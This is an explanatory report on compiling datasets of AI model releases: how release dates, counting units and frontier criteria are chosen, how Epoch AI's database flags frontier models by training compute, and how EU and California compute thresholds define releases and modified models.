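# Building datasets of AI model releases and deciding which releases count as frontier

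## What a record of a model release contains

An AI model is a trained system, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies now release new models many times a year, and research institutes, benchmark companies, economists and bloggers keep lists of them. Each row in a list records a release event, meaning a model, or a group of models launched together, with the date it counts as released. The lists often disagree about how many releases a year contained and how far apart they were, even when nobody has made a mistake, because each compiler must choose what to count and which date to record.

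People want these numbers as evidence for their arguments. Commentators point to rival launches in the same week as a sign that companies are racing. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in June 2026 that if AI can improve itself even slightly, companies should ship faster, and that this seemed to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) is an attempt to check this claim by counting releases. Others worry that shorter intervals between models leave less time for safety testing.

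### The steps of a release

A release usually takes several steps, though developers may skip or reorder them. First, the developer's own staff use a new model for weeks or months before the public sees it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement in April 2026. A model can also stay internal permanently, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, in which case there is no release to record. The wait used to be longer for at least some models. GPT-4 finished pretraining (the main phase of its training) about seven months before its release, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, which attributes today's quicker releases largely to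 competition. Outsiders learn internal dates only when a company discloses them, so few lists could use them.

The developer may next test the model anonymously on Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer can enter an unreleased model under a made-up label. Arena collects votes until the rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model. Members of the public use the model during this period without knowing what it is, but Arena still classes it as unreleased because its weights (the numbers set by training and needed to run the model) are not open and no public service offers it.

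The developer announces the model, sometimes giving access to only a few chosen organisations. Ordinary users get it in an app, and programmers get it through an API, an interface for calling the model from their own software. "General availability" is the developer's label for a release open to all customers after any preview. Release dates can differ by region and between the app and the API. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which analysed 375 releases from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, found that the web app for Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days after the US, while the API opened in both on the same day. About one in nine of the releases reached the EU late or not at all.

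Some developers also publish the weights, though not always on the day they announce the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss were downloadable on the day they were announced. Some users can't run a model even after its weights are published. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running its Kimi K3 model. Commey therefore recommends recording four dates for each model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the release of the weights, and the day a given kind of user could first deploy it.

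A technical paper can appear at any point in this process, and some compilers fall back on its date as the release date. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures how share prices moved around model releases. Its calendar mostly lists launch dates, but the entry for 27 December 2024 is the day a paper was posted to a preprint server. One of the study's windows covers only the recorded release date and the day after, so using the date of a paper posted one day after the launch would exclude the launch day.

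### One launch, five dates

Take an invented model, Plover, whose developer does nothing unusual.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 February | Staff start using Plover internally |
| 3 March | Plover appears on a public testing site under a false name |
| 17 March | The developer freezes the final version and labels it plover-0317 |
| 24 March | Announcement; a few partner firms get access |
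| 31 March | Subscribers can use Plover in the app |
| 7 April | Developers can call a preview through the API |
| 28 April | General availability |
| 12 May | Weights and technical paper |

A compiler could defend 24 March, 31 March, 7 April, 28 April or 12 May as Plover's release date. The earliest and latest are 49 days apart. The announcement and app dates put Plover in the first quarter of the year, while the API date puts it in the second. Suppose a rival launches on 27 March, with its announcement, app and API all on that day. Plover came out three days before the rival by announcement date but four days after it by app date, so the choice of date changes which one appears to have responded to the other.

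The label plover-0317 can mislead because it names a snapshot, a fixed version of a model. Snapshot identifiers often contain a date, but it need not be the day the model became available. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists claude-3-opus-20240229 with a release date of 4 March 2024, four days after the date in its name. The same table gives DeepSeek-V3-0324 the date of the original DeepSeek-V3, 27 December 2024, although "0324" stands for 24 March. *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* (2026) takes its release date for Qwen 3.5 Plus from the digits in the snapshot identifier.

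Time zones cause smaller discrepancies. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) notes that Xiaomi replaced its MiMo model at 06:00 on 25 September, China time. It was still 24 September in London and New York. A one-day discrepancy hardly affects a yearly count, but it can matter a good deal to a claim that two companies launched on the same day.

### Unit, date and inclusion rule

Anyone who builds a dataset of releases has to decide what counts as one release, which date to record for it and which releases to include, whether or not they write these decisions down.

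Each record in a dataset may describe a snapshot, a model, a family or a launch day. Suppose a developer launches two sizes of its Plover family together and a third, the smallest, a week later, then updates the largest in June under the same name. The dataset would have four records for Plover if each describes a snapshot, three if each describes a model, two if each describes a launch day and the June update does not count as a launch, and one if each describes a family.

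Existing lists differ in what they count as a separate release. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies how fast models lose revenue, so it counts each set of weights released on one date and sold under one name and price as a separate product. It treats different reasoning-effort settings of the same version at the same price as a single product. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a large database of models, prefers the version trained with the most computing power when a family has many members. SwiftAlerts leaves out point releases, meaning updates sold under the same name or a small version increment, so that a company cannot climb the chart by renumbering. But a list that relies on names can miss a real change, as when Xiaomi replaced the model behind MiMo's API identifier without changing the identifier.

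The most useful rules for dating a release include a fallback order. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) sorts papers and models by "earliest publicly verifiable release date", which is the first preprint for a paper and the first public availability through an official report, repository, model card or announcement for a model. Later revisions do not change the date. Zhang and colleagues use the earlier of two dates: the release date given by the testing company Artificial Analysis and the first week of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models. A reader can reproduce the dates under either rule. This is harder with Epoch AI's single date field, which accepts a publication, announcement or release date, because the choice is made separately for each row.

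The inclusion rule decides which models get in at all, or which of them earn the label "frontier", roughly the most advanced of their time. There are four common kinds:

- By training compute: a model is frontier if its training took more arithmetic than nearly all others had at its release, the approach in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025).
- By score: a model qualifies by reaching a set level or rank on a benchmark, as when Zhang and colleagues take the top tenth of versions available in the week a model enters.
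- By record: a model counts only if it outscored every earlier release, the default in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).
- By the maintainer's judgement: someone decides that a model is a flagship or a major version, as SwiftAlerts does.

These rules can change a study's findings. Zhang and colleagues estimate that newer rival models account for four fifths of the revenue share that a frontier model loses. That falls to about two thirds when they compare a model only with others arriving in the same week, instead of with everything on sale. A study can also classify releases by company. The stock-market study counts 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek as frontier and 36 releases by everyone else as non-frontier, so a minor Google model could in principle count as frontier when a better Alibaba model could not.

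### Gap and cadence

Put the release events in order, with dates $t_1 \le t_2 \le \dots \le t_n$. A gap is the number of days between two consecutive events:

$$g_i = t_i - t_{i-1}, \qquad i = 2, \dots, n.$$

Cadence is how often events occur. It can be a count per period, $n/T$ for $n$ events in a period of length $T$, or a typical gap. The mean gap is

$$\bar{g} = \frac{t_n - t_1}{n-1},$$

because the gaps add up to the whole stretch from the first event to the last. The mean therefore ignores where the events in between fell. The median gap is the middle value once the gaps stand in order of size (or the average of the middle two).

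In an invented example, company A launches models on 1 June, 21 June and 31 July, and company B on 5 June and 25 June. The gaps between launches in the pooled list are 4, 16, 4 and 36 days, with a mean of 15 days and a median of 10. If A's last launch slips by 30 days, the mean rises to 22.5 and the median stays at 10. The median describes the ordinary interval and is barely affected by long gaps, which raise the mean.

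Suppose B launched two models on 5 June, one large and one small. A list with one row per model would then include a gap of zero days. The gaps would be 4, 0, 16, 4 and 36, so the mean would fall from 15 to 12 and the median from 10 to 4, even though no company had sped up. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) avoids this problem by counting same-day launches from one model family as a single release.

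Pooling companies has a larger effect. On its own, A has gaps of 20 and 40 days, a median of 30, and B has a single gap of 20. The pooled median of 10 is shorter than either, because each of B's launches falls inside one of A's intervals and cuts it in two. It is not a theorem: a company that ships three models in a week and then goes quiet can have a lower median than the whole industry. With companies that release at fairly regular intervals, though, it is what one should expect. Zhang and colleagues put the regular case in a formula. Let a company's unreleased capability grow at rate $g$, and let the company release whenever the improvement reaches a threshold $\Delta^*$. Its own interval is then $\Delta^*/g$, while $N$ such companies with staggered schedules produce a release roughly every

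$$\frac{\Delta^*}{N g}.$$

Doubling $N$ halves the pooled gap and leaves every company's own gap where it was.

In Segreto's counts for 2026, up to mid-July, seven companies together released a flagship every 8 days on average, but the mean gap between flagships was 29 days for Anthropic and 35 for OpenAI. Segreto calls the difference largely a composition effect and notes that adding four more companies would shrink the pooled gap further. One remedy is to summarise each company separately before combining them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) takes a median of medians across eight companies, which keeps a company with few releases from distorting the result.

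Gaps in the record can also distort safety calculations. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for AI that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this kind of acceleration. It divides the rise in a company's capability score by the days between two of its models, and flags a rate at least five times the old trend over three months or more. Mythos Preview scored 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, which is 2.66 times the trend. Ideally, according to the paper, each date would be the day the model became available internally. If someone had that date only for Mythos, and it was six weeks before the release, the interval would fall to 92 days and the ratio would rise to about 3.9,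 even though both models' scores were unchanged.

The gap between a company's own releases is the relevant one for testing time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (28 calendar days) is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. That just fits within Anthropic's gap of 29 days, even if testers take one model at a time, but it is much longer than the 8-day gap pooled across companies. Testers can also start work on the next model before the last one is out. The time they actually get varies more than release cadence would predict. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, reports that the evaluation group METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, while the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Miclchen used an AI model to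 collect these published figures and spot-checked them.

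## Epoch AI's model database: one date field and a frontier set by training compute

Epoch AI describes its database as the largest public database of machine learning models. Its researchers started it to study how fast the computing power used for AI was growing, so people who use it to count releases rely on choices made for a different purpose.

### From 123 systems to 3,731

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. It estimates each system's training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, and plots this against publication date. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. An error of a few weeks in a publication date would not be visible on a chart that covers 70 years.

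By November 2026 the database held 3,731 models, according to Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to its fields. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires a model to have reliable documentation, a component that learns and an actual training run. It does not require public access, and some models are labeled "Unreleased" in the accessibility field. Anyone counting releases has to remove those rows first, but 850 rows have no accessibility entry. There are also 709 rows that name a base model from which the developer fine-tuned the one listed, so some rows are adaptations of models that may have their own rows.

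Epoch AI runs an automated search for new models each week, and its staff add others by hand from news coverage, company announcements, benchmarks and literature reviews. They aim to add major models within two weeks. They typically add the most prominent ones, such as GPT-4, within days, but Epoch AI warns that less prominent models can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010.

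The lag makes counts for recent periods too low, and it's hard to know by how much. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that the yearly number of notable models with a compute estimate had fallen slightly since 2021. It projects 162 such models in 2030 if the fall is real and the whole trend since 2010 continues, or 310 if the fall is only late data entry and growth continues at its pace from 2010 to 2021. A count for the latest quarter has the same problem, because Epoch is still adding rows for that quarter.

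### Three kinds of date in one field

Each row has one date, "Publication date", which Epoch AI defines as "The publication, announcement, or release date of the model". Any of the dates from 24 March to 12 May would qualify for Plover, the invented model. The published list of fields has no column for which kind of date a row contains, so the gap between the dates in two rows could run from one company's announcement to another company's paper.

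Checking the date against the row's link may not help, because the linked document may have appeared weeks after the model. Epoch AI prefers to link to a paper or technical report and uses an announcement only when neither exists.

If Epoch AI knows the month but not the day, it enters the 15th, which is wrong by at most 16 days. If it knows only the year, it enters 1 July, which is wrong by at most about half a year. This is reasonable for studying long-run trends, but it can seriously distort measurements of gaps and clusters in release dates.

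Suppose three developers release models on 3, 11 and 27 May, but the sources give only "May" for each. All three rows get 15 May, so gaps of 8 and 16 days become two gaps of zero. A fourth developer releases a model on 16 May, and its exact date is well documented. The database now shows four releases in two days, although they were spread over 24 days. Similarly, models known only by year are all dated 1 July, which inflates the third quarter's count and lowers the counts for the other quarters.

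No field marks a filled-in date, but a user can estimate how many there are. If the 3,718 dated models were spread evenly across the days of the year, about 122 would fall on the 15th of a month and about 10 on 1 July. A large excess over those numbers would mostly be filled-in dates. A cautious researcher studying clusters would confirm every row with one of these dates from another source or leave it out. Filled-in dates should be rare for recent launches by large companies, whose dates are easy to find, and more common for older and more obscure models.

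### What makes a model notable

Epoch AI marks 1,128 of the models as notable. Under the rules in *Inclusion*, a model needs to meet only one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
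- historical significance on a par with the other criteria
- comparable notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

The cost criterion gets stricter over time. Once the most expensive model has cost more than $100 million, the 1% test replaces the $1 million floor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million, which would raise the threshold to about $5 million. Under the citation criterion, a model can become notable years after its release, because a paper takes time to gather 5,000 citations. The count of notable models for a past year can therefore keep growing.

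Other criteria leave room for judgement. A benchmark is recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. But staff can accept other evidence, as they did for the weather model GraphCast, whose developers had compared it with rivals on a weather database. They can also mark a model as notable for being unusually cheap for its performance. These exceptions are sensible for a research database, but they mean that two careful people applying the written rules to the same month could get different lists.

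Staff also use their judgement to decide how many rows a model family gets. They prefer to list the version that used the most compute, but can add other versions that are notable in their own right. If Plover came in three sizes, it would probably get one row, or two if the smallest became very popular.

Epoch AI's pages give different citation thresholds for notable models. The main database page listed 1,000 in both September 2025 and July 2026, while *Inclusion*, on a page updated in June 2026, listed 5,000. The lower figure also appears in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of compute growth, so it is probably an older rule that was not updated on the main page. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has no entry about the discrepancy. Researchers who want the notable models are better off downloading Epoch AI's own labels than reapplying the criteria.

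### The running top five or top ten

The frontier flag is separate from notability and depends on rank. Let $C_i$ be the training compute of the $i$-th model in order of date. The model is frontier if fewer than $N$ earlier models used more:

$$\#\{\,j < i : C_j > C_i\,\} < N.$$

The test applies on the model's release date, so the model keeps its flag when larger ones overtake it later.

Epoch AI adopted this rule in its 2024 analysis, with $N = 10$. In 2022 its researchers had selected models whose compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average, on a logarithmic scale, in a two-year window. They chose 0.76 because it matched their intuition about which models were frontier. Adding small models to the database changes the average used in the 2022 rule but not the top ten. On the same data, frontier compute grew by a factor of 3.7 a year under the old rule and 5.3 under the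 new one.

Other definitions of the frontier compare a model's training compute with that of the largest model so far. In a 2023 analysis of Epoch AI's data, Andrew Lohn counted models within 10% of the previous record holder's compute. Under that rule, one unusually large model can exclude all the others. According to earlier work cited by Sevilla and colleagues, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017, so a Go-playing program would have set the bar for almost three years. In a top ten, AlphaGo Zero takes up only one place. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also sets thresholds relative to the largest training run of the time. For its forecasts, Epoch AI counted notable models with more than 10% of the largest run's compute, and the historical median was three a year.

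There is a good case for ranking by compute. The systems in Sevilla and colleagues' paper range from about 30,000 training operations in the 1950s to nearly $10^{24}$ by 2022, and no benchmark could compare the first neural networks with GPT-3. Compute also puts a Go program, an image classifier and a chatbot on one scale. Benchmarks have to be replaced once the best models get nearly everything right, but a ranking by compute does not. The compute needed to count as frontier also rises as larger models are released, unlike a fixed threshold in a law. Epoch AI called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have" in 2024.

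It is unclear whether $N$ is now five or ten. Epoch AI gave ten in its documentation overview in June 2026 and on its main page in July, but in November it defined the "Frontier model" field as the top five. It also uses the top five for the language model compute trend in *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, and used five to define frontier language models in a study of how long training runs last. The *Changelog* records that the criterion for the flag "was clarified" on 2 May 2025 but gives neither the old wording nor the new. Five is the better guess for the current flags because it is in the field's definition. A user could check by downloading the file, ranking the models by compute on each date, and seeing which $N$ reproduces the flags.

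### Twelve invented models

Suppose the ten largest models so far used 20, 16, 12, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units of compute, where a unit could be $10^{25}$ FLOP. A new model has to beat 8 to enter the top five and 2 to enter the top ten. Twelve models then come out, one every 20 days. The table shows these two bars as they stood on each model's release day.

| Model | Compute | Top-5 bar | In top 5? | Top-10 bar | In top 10? |
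|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| B | 3.5 | 9 | No | 3 | Yes |
| C | 14 | 9 | Yes | 3.5 | Yes |
| D | 7 | 10 | No | 4 | Yes |
| E | 25 | 10 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| F | 5.5 | 12 | No | 6 | No |
| G | 11 | 12 | No | 6 | Yes |
| H | 30 | 12 | Yes | 7 | Yes |
| I | 6.5 | 14 | No | 8 | No |
| J | 13 | 14 | No | 8 | Yes |
| K | 40 | 14 | Yes | 9 | Yes |
| L | 15 | 16 | No | 10 | Yes |

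Model A, at 9, beats the 8 in fifth place, so the bar for the top five rises to 9. B falls below that bar but beats the 3 now in tenth place. C enters at 14, which raises the top-five bar to 10. The top-ten bar has reached 6 by the time F comes out, so F misses it with 5.5. F would have passed 40 days earlier, when D came out and the top-ten bar was 4.

The top-five rule flags A, C, E, H and K. The top-ten rule also flags B, D, G, J and L, and only F and I fail both. G, J and L all used more compute than A, but they miss the top-five flag because they came out later, when a model needed more compute to qualify.

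So the top-ten rule finds twice as many frontier releases in the same 220 days, with a mean gap of about 24 days instead of 50 under the top-five rule. The choice hardly affected Epoch AI's original estimate of growth in frontier compute, which stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year when Epoch AI tried every $N$ from 5 to 20 on its real data. That doesn't mean a count of releases would be equally stable, because the growth estimate is stable only since models near the top follow roughly the same slope however many are included.

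### Models without a compute figure

Epoch AI can rank a model by training compute only if it has a figure for that compute. In November 2026, it had one for 1,429 models, or 38% of the database, and 138 models were flagged as frontier. Many of the models without a figure are minor ones that would never have come close to the frontier, but some are leading models. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models that it believes used at least $10^{25}$ FLOP has 33 entries, and eight have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

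A missing compute figure for one large model can also change which other models count as frontier, and make frontier releases look more frequent. Suppose E's developer had disclosed nothing and E had no figure. E would lose its flag, and the top-five bar would be lower for later models. The bar would be 10 when G was released with 11, 12 when J was released with 13, and 14 when L was released with 15. All three would pass, and the number of frontier releases would rise from five to seven.

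Where a figure exists, it may be a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods for estimating undisclosed compute. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and the other counts operations from the model's size and training data. A "Confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within 10 and a "Speculative" one within about 30. Some estimates rely on remarks about training cost. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* notes that Anthropic had put the cost of training Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. From comments like this, Epoch AI estimated that the model used between $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP, a range that runs from below most of the models on the list to above nearly all of them.

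When even such hints are missing, Epoch AI may infer compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's scores. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly twice the true figure. Epoch AI used this method for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, among others. The compute ranking of these models therefore depends on benchmarks, which weakens one of the main arguments for ranking by compute. The method is also likely to overestimate compute, because if a developer has found a more efficient way to train, its model scores higher than the curve predicts for its compute. The database has a field for the estimation method, so users can filter these estimates out.

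### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, yet Epoch AI concluded that GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training, the stage after pretraining. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, the new methods let a developer spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match a model that previously took $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in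 principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and more compute for experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

Epoch AI's published estimates allow a rough check of whether GPT-5 would have earned a frontier flag. Among earlier models with an estimate, the five largest by training compute were Grok 4 at about $50 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP (Epoch AI's summary of its findings) and, from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Grok-3 at 46, Claude Opus 4 at 15, GPT-4.5 at 6.4 and Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2, all in units of $10^{25}$ FLOP. GPT-5 would have needed more than 5.2 to enter the top five, and it very likely used less than GPT-4.5's 6.4. Under the top-ten rule, it would have needed more than 3.6.

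Even that narrow range may not exist. Meta had announced Behemoth but was still training it, and its compute figure was preliminary. In September 2025 Epoch AI put it at more than three times GPT-4's compute, which would be over 6.3 and would leave GPT-5 almost no room to qualify. If Behemoth doesn't count because nobody could use it, the threshold falls to 5.0.

GPT-4.5's figure is also uncertain. For a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision usual for training, and large runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of that peak. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives about $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and multiplying the high ends gives about $70 \times 10^{25}$. Both are above the $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ on the list. If the true figure is in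 that range, GPT-5 could have used less compute than GPT-4.5 and still have made the top five comfortably.

We cannot tell from this evidence whether GPT-5 was a frontier model by compute, but it was one by performance, since Epoch AI called it a new state-of-the-art model. Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, although the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. A compute flag is therefore a good record of who ran the largest training runs but, for 2023 to 2025, a poor substitute for a list of the best models. Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to produce the best models again, with GPT-6 probably using more compute than GPT-4.5.

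That difference can get lost when others republish the data. In March 2026, DataHub, a site that republishes datasets, offered a copy of Epoch AI's files. It described the frontier file as "the most capable models at each point in time" and the flag as marking whether a model was state-of-the-art at release. It also gave the number of entries as about 1,600, more than ten times the number of models that carried the flag in November. The most likely reason is that the site counted lines of text, and the notes in a single entry can run over many lines.

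## Compute thresholds in law and the releases they capture

Lawmakers also define advanced models by training compute, but they use a fixed number of operations instead of a rank. A law has to define what counts as a release and when an altered model becomes a new one, because companies' duties depend on both definitions. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 differ on both.

### Lines at $10^{23}$, $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$

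The lower of the AI Act's two tiers covers general-purpose AI models. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. That much compute is typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Some models that meet both criteria are still not general-purpose, such as a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP that can only transcribe speech.

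The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk". Their providers must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and secure them against theft. A model belongs in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total meets this criterion, and the Commission can designate others.

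A provider can contest the presumption, for example with benchmark results. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change over time, so a model above $10^{25}$ FLOP could be excluded from the upper tier if it is far enough behind the leaders. The legal standard is relative, like Epoch AI's top-ten rule, and only the presumption is fixed. A list of every model above $10^{25}$ FLOP may therefore include some that are not classified as having systemic risk.

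The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

California set its threshold ten times higher. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has no exception for models that newer ones have surpassed. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

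### The legal date of a release

Under the AI Act, a provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Commission's examples include offering the model through an API, a download, a cloud service, a chatbot or a mobile app, and whichever is available first sets the date. Claude 3 Opus's web app arrived late in the EU, but its API opened there on the same day as in the US, so the web app's delay did not change the model's legal release date.

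A company also places a model on the market when it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This applies even if no one outside the company uses the model.

SB 53's duties apply when a developer deploys a frontier model, which means letting a third party use, copy or modify it, or combine it with other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so giving METR four weeks to evaluate GPT-5 before launch would not have been a deployment.

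Suppose Plover, the invented model whose possible release dates ran from 24 March to 12 May, is large enough for both laws. Its SB 53 date is 24 March, when partner firms got access, provided they were given the model to use and not to test. The anonymous trial that began on 3 March probably falls under the exception for evaluation. If all the partners are American and sell nothing in Europe, Plover's EU date is 31 March, when subscribers got the app. But it could be as early as 3 February if staff were already using Plover to run a service for European customers.

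The AI Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed $10^{25}$ FLOP or will cross it. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, so the notification date can be months before any outsider sees the model. A list built from notifications would include training runs that never led to a release.

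SB 53 is more useful for compiling a list because it requires developers to publish a transparency report, including the model's release date, before or at deployment. However, the law does not define "release date", so a developer with a staged launch has some choice about which day to report. The report also does not have to include the model's training compute.

### When a modified model is new

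The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pretraining run, and it treats anything the same provider later does to the model, before or after launch, as part of the same model. A company that spent a year adding new post-training to one pretrained model and sold the results under five names would have placed one model on the market. The guidelines mention distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw, so even Plover's smaller sizes might not count as separate models.

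If another company modifies the model, the Commission uses a compute test. The modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute:

$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}.$$

For an original model trained with $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the threshold is $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's compute because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat small and large models unequally.

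The modifier often cannot know or estimate the original model's compute. The bar is then a third of the legal threshold, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP for other general-purpose models. In this example, that is a sixth of what the bar would have been if the modifier had known the original's compute. The Commission thought in 2025 that few modifications would reach the bar.

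SB 53 requires developers to publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The law gives no test for "substantially", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. Two companies could therefore make similar updates and only one of them have to report a new version, which would make report counts unreliable for comparing companies.

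Updates can also push a model over either threshold, since both laws add later training to the original total. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, then spends $3 \times 10^{25}$ on reinforcement learning for an update. The total is now $1.1 \times 10^{26}$, so the update is a frontier model in California although the original was not. The original was already above the EU threshold, so the update does not change the EU count.

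### Two forecasts from 2025

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimated how many models such thresholds would capture by the end of 2028. Its authors, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, built the forecast in steps:

1. They projected the total compute used for AI. Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023 suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, and another analyst's forecast suggested 3.4. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produced 4.1.
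2. They assigned 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest went to experiments and to running models for users.
3. They assumed a share for the year's largest training run. Historically it had mostly been between 10% and 50% of all training compute.
4. They divided the compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

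"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" gives a median forecast of 165 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For $10^{26}$ FLOP, the median is 81, with an interval of 45 to 148. The paper also considers a relative threshold that captures every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median forecast for that threshold is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with an interval of 6 to 35.

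The first step looks somewhat high so far. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total computing capacity from AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, which is closer to the lower of the two inputs. However, Kumar and Manning expected their medians to be too low because they used only notable models. They also warned that the totals are not counts of regulated models. Some of the models would be available only in China, for example, while companies that modify other developers' models could add to the number that are regulated.

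A month later, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its median for 2030 was 235. If the count grew at a constant percentage rate between those two dates, it would be about 120 at the end of 2028, well above Kumar and Manning's median but inside their interval. Epoch AI counted only distinct training runs, which is close to the EU's rule, so it treated DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by further training V3, as one model.

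### Checking the forecasts

Epoch AI's list of 33 models at or above $10^{25}$ FLOP is the obvious check, but its entries stop around mid-2025, so it mainly shows how uncertain the starting point was. Epoch AI labels 9 of the entries high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative. Of the 25 with a compute figure, 13 are below $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so any of them would fall below the threshold if its compute were overestimated by a factor of three. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI can't rule out that they are above it.

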